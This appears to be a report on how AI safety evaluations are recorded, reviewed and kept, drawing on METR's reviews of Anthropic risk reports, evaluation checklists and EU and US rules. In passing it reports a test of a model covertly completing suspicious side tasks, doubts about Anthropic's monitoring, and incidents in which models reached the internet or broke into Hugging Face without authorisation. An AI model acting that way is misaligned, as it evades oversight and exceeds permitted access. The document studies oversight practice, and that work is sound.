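For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic gave METR answers to more than two dozen questions, the draft of an internal review, and a version of its report with five passages that the public version leaves out. METR also had its own measurements, including a time horizon for the model. Much of what changed METR's mind came from the answers and was not in Anthropic's report.

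One exchange concerned Anthropic's automated scan of the model's training environments for any that rewarded seeking power. METR at first had a significant objection to the information about this scan, but reduced it to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results and details of a human review. Anthropic also told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that a basic human check found nothing more worrying in those than in the rest. METR accepted this but remained slightly unsure. It relied on Anthropic's description of the check. A successor would need the list of environments where the scan failed and the notes from the people who checked them.

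Anthropic's report said that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, when told to do so. In another exchange, Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions are reasonable, but someone who read only the report would not have known about the problems that prompted them.

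METR labelled the objections it dropped or softened because of private correspondence, so a successor at least knows which correspondence to ask for. It also published two reviews, one of the report dated 11 February 2026 and one of a revised version it received on 3 March. METR recommends the February review because it covers the report as METR originally received it, and each review has an appendix on the differences between the two. Publishing both is good practice because the later review alone would not have let readers judge how strong Anthropic's case was before an outsider helped to improve it.

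### Support that arrived afterwards

METR added that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record of use is relevant to whether the model is safe, but it cannot help show that Anthropic had good grounds for its conclusion when it wrote the report, because most of that evidence did not exist yet. A successor may want to answer either question, so the evaluation record should date every piece of evidence.

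In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any of Anthropic's weaker models was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by taking over research and development in some field. METR also used some non-public material from Anthropic and information from its own previous review. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

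METR mainly criticized a survey in which Anthropic asked employees about their use of the model. It thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing response as negative.

Suppose a survey asks ten randomly chosen employees whether the model could replace a researcher, and none of them thinks it could. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of all staff could still think so. If one of the ten had not answered, the limit would be 28%, and if that person would have said yes, it would be 39%. The limit therefore depends more on what the missing answer would have been than on whether nine or ten answers are counted. A successor can test each possibility only if the record contains the individual responses and the exact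 questions.

As with the Opus 4.6 report, METR reviewed both the original and an updated version, and recommended its review of the original. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the updated version, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### The same rating for different reasons

METR's October 2026 review drew on much less information. It covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could check whether the argument was coherent, but they had to trust that Anthropic had run its tests properly and described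 the results fairly.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

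METR's best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Anthropic's argument was broader and included claims about its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its ability to limit the damage from misbehaviour.

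These reasons may stop holding at different times. If the next model is much more capable, METR's reason for agreeing immediately becomes weaker, even if Anthropic's safeguards and training are as good as before. If the record said only "the external reviewer agreed", a successor would keep the old rating when it should be reassessed.

Anthropic acknowledged some of these weaknesses in its August report. The limitations it lists include that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that they may recognise tests more often. The two organisations seem to disagree less about what could be wrong than about how confident to be after allowing for it. Recording each side's confidence as a probability could make that easier to see.

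In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated R&D. A record that merged the risk rating and the threshold finding into one conclusion would have hidden this disagreement.

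More data did not remove the need for judgment in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study noted that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed before publication, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Even with all the evidence, a successor might reach a different answer from METR. To find out why, the successor would need METR's notes on how it weighed each item.

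### Records the reviewers lacked

Some gaps would have remained even if Anthropic had shared every document, because nobody had written down the relevant reasoning. In the pilot, Anthropic rated how complex a model's actions would have to be to cause certain kinds of harm, but did not explain how it reached those ratings. METR treated this as a significant issue because the required complexity depended on precautions inside the company that METR knew little about. A page of working for each rating would have let METR check it.

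Anthropic also never specified how often Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave, or in what way, before the company would doubt its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. METR raised this as a minor issue, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any observed rate of misbehaviour can look acceptable if nobody has named an unacceptable one beforehand. METR made a similar complaint about Anthropic's evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities, which was mainly a small survey of its employees, with few predictions about which long tasks the model would fail. A reviewer could have checked a written prediction that Opus 4.6 could not complete a particular week-long project.

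In other cases the evidence existed but METR could not inspect it. METR used Anthropic's estimates of effective compute to judge how far Opus 4 had advanced on earlier models. Effective compute is how much computation would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR judged that the only redactions material to its assessment were those covering these estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR could have checked the estimates if it had been given access to the calculation and the training logs behind it, if necessary on Anthropic's own computers.

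The pilot review also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because the claim "we found no concerning incidents" is only as reliable as the search behind it. Events in 2026 supported this recommendation. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed the first three of its four cases of unauthorised access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

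The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident in them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases as serious.

The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened before Anthropic finished its February report on that model and METR reviewed it. The transcripts were in Anthropic's files, but nobody found the incident for another six months, so neither organisation could take it into account. Knowing about it might not have changed METR's conclusion.

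## Testing whether a record is complete enough

METR found the gaps in Anthropic's reasoning while reviewing finished reports. An evaluation team can find many of the gaps in its own record earlier, while the people who can fill them still work there. The quickest method is a checklist, which shows whether each item is present. A better but slower method is to give the record to someone who took no part in the work and see what they can do with it.

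### STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for one kind of dangerous-capability test, benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse. It lists 28 criteria for what a developer's public report should contain about these benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The group revised its draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

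Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report scores nothing if it misses the minimum, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and one point if it meets both. For example, a report earns half a point if it gives a confidence interval for a score, and a full point if it also gives the number of runs and labels the interval clearly.

All the information has to be in the report itself. A developer that leaves out the scores of human experts loses the marks, even if the benchmark's creators published those scores elsewhere. But a developer can withhold sensitive details without penalty if it gives them to an independent body, such as AISI, which then vouches for them in the report. A report could therefore score well even if a successor would still have to get the prompts from somebody else.

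McCaslin and colleagues warn that the criteria measure only how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. The criteria also exclude red-teaming and studies with human volunteers, which raise other questions about what to report.

### What three reports from 2025 left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to reports on three models released that spring: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers independently scored most of the tests and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

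| Category | Criteria | What the report should contain | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would show an ability is present or absent, an example question | No report gave an example question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, origin of the answer key, details of the graders | OpenAI explained its changes to one test clearly, but not the effect of the format it chose for another |
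| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | No report gave full details of elicitation |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | On a virology test that all three companies used, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals |
| Comparison with people | 5 | Human scores and how the testers got them, or the reason for having none | On the same virology test, only Google DeepMind left out human scores |
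| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, any disagreements | No report specified concretely which results would have changed its conclusion |

The study's summary counts 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automatic graders. Of the 23, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, which is worth between 5.5 and 11 points. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

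One omission from OpenAI's record hid a real difference between two models. SecureBio's virology test measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had reported which version it used, but not that this version might be too easy to distinguish the two models. A successor who continued from OpenAI's scores would have assumed that progress had stopped.

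Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. Publishing one question with the pathogen's name blacked out would have helped.

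These results describe past practice at three companies over about ten weeks, and Reed and colleagues thought reports were already becoming more detailed. They chose companies that were unusually open for the time, since some others had published too little to score.

### Missing settings in public results

Two larger projects from 2026 measured gaps in public results across all kinds of AI tests. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) created a common file format for results and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results by May. The results came in 31 formats. With each format weighted equally, an average of 23% of results include the temperature, and 23% include the limit on output length.

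The platform that served the model appears in 27% of results by that measure but in 2% of all individual results, so the largest sources must rarely name it. Some of these blanks may be harmless, because the format has a separate field for the software used by testers who host a model themselves.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines this database with descriptions of models and benchmarks, and flags what is missing. Its lenient reproducibility check requires only the temperature and output limit for an ordinary benchmark, plus the harness, the plan and the run limits for an agent test. Even so, 96.5% of about 50,000 results lacked at least one required item, and no agent result included the plan or the run limits. A result that passed could still be hard to repeat, because the check doesn't cover random seeds or hardware.

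In 180 cases where both a developer and an independent evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the independent evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Descriptions of the benchmarks were also thin, containing a median of 10.7% of the expected information.

These figures measure what people have published in a form that the projects could collect. A developer with a blank entry may have a complete record in its own files, or may have given the temperature in a document that nobody converted. Readers still need the missing settings when results conflict. Ghosh and colleagues found 181 measurements that more than one organisation had reported, and the scores for 94 of them differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether the model, the harness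 or chance caused the difference.

### Which formats would help a successor

Two other lists are meant for people who need to understand a test or its result. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) contains 27 questions about who made a test, what it measures, how it was built, how it works and how reliable it is. The factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, states that the test has 80 questions, that GPT-4 judges the answers, and that GPT-4 agrees with people 80% of the time. A factsheet describes a test for anyone who might use it, so it has no place to record one team's runs.

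OpenAI published its list in May 2026 as a proposal for standards on third-party evaluations. It covers the claim, the content of the test, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. OpenAI says the aim is to give decision makers enough detail to understand the result, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The list does not include transcripts, code or the score of each run.

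| Format | What one record describes | Main readers | What a successor could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A developer's chemical or biological test and its conclusion | Outside experts judging a public report | Review the argument, but not the individual scores |
| Eval Factsheets | A benchmark, whoever runs it | People choosing or interpreting a benchmark | Learn how the test works |
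| Every Eval Ever | The settings and scores of one evaluation run, with an optional file of individual answers | Researchers comparing results | Re-score answers and compare later models, if the optional file is there; re-run only with the code and test environment as well |
| Evaluation Cards | Public results and documents about a model or benchmark, with gaps flagged | Researchers and, in a plain-language version, officials | Find out what to request from the predecessor |
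| OpenAI's list | The claim, set-up and checks behind a third-party result | Decision makers | Review the assessment in outline and begin a list of settings |

None of these would be enough by itself for any of a successor's three tasks. Every Eval Ever comes closest for scores, because its optional file can hold an agent's full sequence of tool calls. It also keeps conflicting results, such as the scores of 63.7 and 48.8 that two teams reported for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark because they had used different harnesses. But it has no place to record the argument that a score is low enough to be safe, which is STREAM's strongest area.

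An evaluation team could store its scores in the Every Eval Ever format and use STREAM's interpretation criteria as headings for its reasoning file. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM checklist, think it would extend fairly easily to other fields, such as cybersecurity. The team would still have to add the harness code, the machine images and the transcripts of any runs it dropped to the record.

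### A proposal for scientific papers

These forms are all voluntary. In May 2026, four Oxford researchers proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require some of this information. Their proposal, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), covers papers that claim a highly capable model is below a threshold of concern, adequately safeguarded or fit for release. They argue that such claims are the most consequential in the field and often the hardest to reproduce.

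Authors would list every safety claim in the paper, the evidence needed to check it, and the exact system and conditions they tested. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

- **Public.** The authors publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and can make the claim at full strength.
- **Controlled.** Publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel examines the material and publishes a short statement on whether it supports the claim.
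- **Restricted.** Nobody outside may see the material. The authors can mention the result as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure they could find. Yet Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and its capability tests relied largely on internal methods, so outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

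The evidence for such claims, like the transcript of a successful attack, is often dangerous itself. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a qualified independent reader needs to see it, but that it need not be made public. They point to medical ethics boards, which examine patients' data in confidence, and to the teams that study software flaws before anyone announces them.

This reply is convincing for most material, but less so for a test too sensitive for any outsider to see. In that case, the rule would weaken the published claim without making the evidence easier to check. The proposal's coverage is also limited, because a developer can release a model based on its own risk report without ever submitting a paper, and the confidential panel would start with at most five papers per conference cycle. The tiers would still be useful in an evaluation record, because a successor could see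 from them which claims an outsider had checked against the evidence.

An invented submission in the proposal also shows the limits of forms. In its list of claims, safety training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. According to its scope statement, nobody estimated the AI judge's error rate, yet the panel shows that the judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of 200 sample prompts. Someone who only checked that each box contained an answer would pass both entries, but someone who had to explain the result would probably question them.

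### A trial handover

The experienced-auditor test suggests a more direct check, which is to have a competent outsider try to use the record. The auditing standard does not require this, but it limits reliance on oral explanations, which suggests the main rule for the check should be that the outsider may not talk to the people who wrote the record.

Batzner and colleagues have done something similar with public records. They re-ran three models on 14 sets of questions from HELM, a benchmark collection with published results, and compared each new score with the official one. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the overall match as good. Several of the mismatches could be traced to a cause:

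- In one test, the old and new runs used different questions, although the researchers had followed the same recipe. Part of the software had changed the order of the rows from which it selected them.
- In another, the official answers from one family of models were blank and had scored zero. The new answers were not blank, and some scored above zero.
- In a third, about 92% of scores agreed, which fits ordinary random variation.

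Other, smaller differences remained. The researchers note that when a record doesn't describe how the model was served, a comparison can expose a discrepancy without revealing its cause. Their study tested only whether scores on single questions and answers could be reproduced. A trial handover of a dangerous-capability evaluation would also have to cover agent runs and the safety conclusion.

For Model A, the team could choose an evaluator who knows network intrusion but had no part in the test, and give them three working days. A colleague who also took no part would keep the final scores hidden at first and collect the evaluator's questions without answering them. The trial has three stages.

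1. **Re-score a sample.** The outsider applies the written scoring rules to the transcripts. Model A has only ten, so the sample is all of them. In a larger evaluation it should include a random selection and every run that the team dropped or regraded. This stage comes first because someone who knows the official score may drift towards it.
2. **Explain the conclusion.** With the full record now open, the outsider writes one page on what the team concluded, which evidence and assumptions it relied on, and what would have changed its mind. Somebody other than the authors should compare this page with the reasoning file, since authors tend to fill gaps from memory without noticing.
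3. **Re-run a subset.** The outsider rebuilds the three-machine network from the stored files, checks that a known solution captures the flag, and then runs Model A four times.

The last stage tests whether the stored materials still produce valid runs. Four runs are too few to check the score, because even if Model A's true success rate is 25%, it will fail all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

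The team should count particular failures, because an overall pass or fail would not show what to repair.

| What to count | Example from Model A | Gap it usually reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that the outsider scores differently | Drops run 5 as a refusal, where the team counted a failure | An ambiguous scoring rule, or a mistake by either side |
| Totals that the outsider cannot recalculate | Gets two in ten instead of two in eight | No written rule for dropping runs |
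| Steps missing from the explanation, or wrong | Cannot say why the team used the single-attempt rate | A judgment that the team never wrote down |
| Claims with no evidence behind them | Finds "no leaked answers" but no log of the check | A missing file, or a check that nobody did |
| Settings that the outsider has to guess | Does not know whether to retry a failed request | An incomplete configuration record |
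| Files that do not open or run | The third machine needs a password that only one engineer has | A missing key, permission or software package |
| Failures of the known solution | The solution script stops at the second machine | A test environment that has changed since the original runs |
| Hours before the first valid run | Two of the three days | Materials that exist but lack instructions |

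Some failures have causes outside the record. If the developer has withdrawn Model A, the outsider can still do everything except the last four runs, and the team should note the missing access separately. The team should also sort the outsider's written questions, improving the index where the record already contained the answer and adding new material where only an author could answer.

Even with full agreement on 30 random transcripts, the overall disagreement rate could still be almost 10%, by the same arithmetic as for reading transcripts. Where confidentiality allows, someone from a different organisation is a better choice of tester than a colleague, who may already know what the team means by "attempt" and pass a record that people elsewhere would not understand.

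A three-day trial by one person takes little time compared with a major evaluation. It needs about half the 40 to 60 hours per paper that Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate for their confidential panel, a total shared among five to seven people. That is still too much for every routine test, so teams should reserve the trial for evaluations that a release decision depends on. They should hold it before they freeze the record, so that they can still add what is missing. They should then give the repaired parts to a new reader, because the first one now knows the answers.

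## Keeping the record and controlling access to it

After the trial handover, the team freezes its record. Somebody then has to store it for years and decide who may read which parts. For most dangerous-capability evaluations, publishing the whole record would do too much harm, though it would be simplest for successors, because they could use it without asking anyone.

### Why the team cannot publish everything

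Some of the record, such as the transcripts of Model A's two successful attacks, is dangerous in itself. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that detailed transcripts could reveal information about particular pathogens, harness methods and weaknesses in safeguards.

Published test questions can also leak into training data. Evaluators can limit this by putting a canary string, a unique line of random characters, in every test file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. This protects a test only if developers do the search and people who copy the questions also copy the string.

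Trade secrets are a third problem. A record may contain details competitors could use about how the developer trained the model or built its safety filters. The model's raw reasoning is also commercially sensitive, because competitors could use it to train their own models, a technique called distillation. But evaluators need the reasoning for their validity checks.

These reasons apply to different parts of the record and expire at different times. A harness design from 2026 may have little commercial value by 2029, while instructions for making a pathogen will still be dangerous. Marking the whole record "confidential" would therefore restrict some parts unnecessarily and others for longer than needed.

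### A record in three layers

A better arrangement divides the record by the harm that each part could do. For Model A, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Contents | Who holds it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The claim, the score and number of runs, the threshold, the conclusion and its assumptions; a list of what is missing and why | The evaluator, on its website | Anyone |
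| Restricted working record | Configuration, harness code, scoring file, reasoning file, objections, and transcripts with the dangerous commands masked | The evaluator, with a second copy at an independent body | A successor or regulator with a duty of confidence |
| Sealed material | Full transcripts of the successes, methods of defeating safeguards, raw reasoning, flags and worked solutions, the developer's confidential answers | The evaluator, the developer or a government body, on isolated computers | Named people, for a stated purpose, under supervision |

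A successor can do most of a review from the working record. In the masked transcript of run 2, for example, the successor could see that Model A passed through the second machine and reached the third, without seeing the command it used to break in. Anyone who doubted the masked part could ask to read the full transcript in a supervised room. Each sealed file should have a review date, so that material moves to a lower layer when it is no longer dangerous or valuable.

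The evaluator should hold the main copy of the working record, because a developer could benefit from losing evidence against its own model. But evaluators can close, lose staff or suffer a break-in, so the table includes a second copy at a body that neither the evaluator nor the developer controls, such as a government institute or a commercial archive. The contract should name that body and state who takes over the main copy if the evaluator closes.

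### Fingerprints and a log of changes

A successor who receives the files in 2029 needs to know that nobody has altered them. File fingerprints, also called hashes, make this possible. A common method, SHA-256, produces codes of 64 characters, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same code. The team does three things when it freezes the record:

1. It calculates a fingerprint for every file, including the sealed ones.
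2. It lists the file names and fingerprints in an index.
3. It calculates the fingerprint of the index and publishes that single code, with the date, in the public summary.

The successor repeats the calculation. If the fingerprints match, the files are the ones the team had on that date. The public can't read the sealed transcripts from their fingerprints, but an outsider could guess the contents of a very short file. If a sealed file contained only "2 of 8", they could calculate the fingerprints of "1 of 8", "2 of 8" and so on until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

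Matching fingerprints do not prove that the record is complete. If the team had deleted run 4 before making the index, every fingerprint would still match. Numbering each run in a log as it starts would make a missing run easier to notice. The developer's server logs provide a separate check, since they should show the same ten runs on 12 and 13 October.

Later corrections go into a dated log, with the name of the person and the reason, as in an auditor's file. The team can make the log hard to rewrite by including the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one:

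hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n),

where H is the fingerprint method and hₙ is the code after entry n. If somebody changes entry 3, its code changes, and so does every code after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the change. The same log should show who opened the sealed material, when and for what purpose.

### What developers must keep under the EU Code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has detailed rules on such records. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Nvidia, two of the six companies in the White House accord, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

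*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which covers only the most advanced models, sets out what a developer must send to the EU's AI Office in a "Model Report" before putting such a model on the market. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its view that the risks are acceptable and to describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 requires all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and a description of the tasks, scoring and elicitation.

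The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any other transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. For Model A, that would mean five of the ten transcripts, plus run 4 if the draw missed it, because the team's decision to drop that run changed the score. In a large evaluation, five samples can easily miss a behaviour that occurs in one run in ten. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must then supply "a sufficiently large number".

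Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer can remove sensitive material from the summary. Each update to the full report must have a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. That is three years longer than auditors keep their working papers, but a description contains much less than a transcript. The chapter sets no retention period for transcripts, although a developer that deleted them could not answer a request for more samples. Developers must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments,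 but the ten-year rule does not clearly cover this information. They need not compile it until the AI Office asks, and by then the people who made the decisions may have left.

The developer must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without permission. This rule is sensible because it protects private tests, but it means the developer's archive may hold the evaluator's report and none of its transcripts. The chapter binds only developers, so it does not require the evaluator to keep the transcripts either. That requirement has to be in the contract between the developer and the evaluator.

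Samwald and colleagues also require evaluations to be reproducible. They define reproducibility almost as Paskov and colleagues do, as consistent results from the same data, methods, code and conditions, so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on the work. Their examples of how a developer can show it include giving the AI Office adequate amounts of data and code, along with documentation of the test environment and elicitation methods. They also include a successful peer review, which need not involve running anything, so a developer could claim reproducibility without giving anyone the means to repeat the test.

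### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

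The Commission's interest in safety incidents has grown since then. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

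These powers give developers a stronger reason to keep good records, because an official may now ask for the records. They are less helpful to a successor from a private firm, who has no right to see what the AI Office receives.

### The replication rule that New York dropped

Two American states came close to requiring records that would be more useful to a successor. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have made developers record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The June 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, included the same requirement in almost the same words.

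SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE covered the procedure but not the whole evaluation record. For Model A, a developer would have had to keep the harness, prompts and settings, but perhaps not the argument that defenders would notice a failed attack. Neither text gave third parties a general right to see the material. SB 1047 did require an annual outside audit and let the auditor see unredacted material where needed, but this version of RAISE had no such requirement.

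Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They bring the law closer to a transparency act that California passed after the veto.

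The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June article and replaces it with one that drops the replication rule and requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Developers who redact a published document must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years.

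| Text | Status | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety chapter | Voluntary, in use | A detailed description of evaluations and results | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Tests and results, in enough detail to replicate the procedure | While the model is available, plus five years |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Repealed by the 2026 amendment | Tests and results, in enough detail to replicate the procedure | While the model is in use, plus five years |
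| RAISE, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Whatever the developer redacts from published documents | Five years |

The last row covers much less than it seems to. If a developer publishes a one-page summary of Model A's test, the amended law does not require anyone to keep the transcripts, because they were never in the document and so were not redacted from it. The law's list of penalties also does not include failure to retain redacted material.

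Hochul's objection about specificity was reasonable, since "sufficient detail" could mean anything from a paragraph to a terabyte of data. But the state could have kept the rule and had a regulator define the phrase with a list of required items, like the configuration record for Model A. The amended law creates an office that can make regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so New York may still be able to restore part of the rule.

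### Levels of access for outside evaluators

If the law gives a successor no right to see the record, access depends on the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that companies and evaluators could use in their negotiations. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to work.

| Level | Access to the model | Records of the developer's own tests | Time |
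|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and see the reasoning; use versions with fewer refusals; switch safety filters on or off | Statements about the results, including any that conflict | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probability of each token | Also a detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also see and change the model's internal calculations | Also full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

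The 20 days come from the EU's safety chapter, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had less time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had no more than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think the leading companies can provide AL2 now. They suggest AL3 when a model shows a large jump in ability, when a release decision depends on the results, or when better privacy tools make such deep access safe.

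The levels suit a first evaluator better than a successor. To review the test of Model A, a successor needs full transcripts, which developers provide only at AL3, but does not need access to the model. To re-run the test, the successor needs little more than AL1 access to the right version, along with the predecessor's code and machine images. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, and companies should do so for a successor. Letting an evaluator read a masked transcript poses far less risk to a developer than giving access to the model's internal workings, so there is no good reason to withhold transcripts until the evaluator also gets that access.

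### Explaining what is missing

Readers of a public summary can't judge a gap if they don't know it exists. Each redaction should come with a short statement of what kind of information is missing, why, who removed it and where the full text is. The most useful addition is the view of an outsider who has read the full text. For run 2 of Model A, the statement might read: "Commands 131 to 141 were removed because they attack a program still in wide use. An outside reviewer has seen them and confirms that the model took the intended route."

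METR did something similar in its pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage report. It identified the redactions that mattered to its assessment, so a successor would know what to ask for first. Such a statement is just as valuable when it reports a serious gap. In its October 2026 study, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, so readers know they cannot fully check the study's conclusion from the published version.

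The amended RAISE Act requires developers to describe and justify their redactions but does not require an outsider's opinion on them, so readers have to trust the developer.

### Leaks, lawsuits and cost

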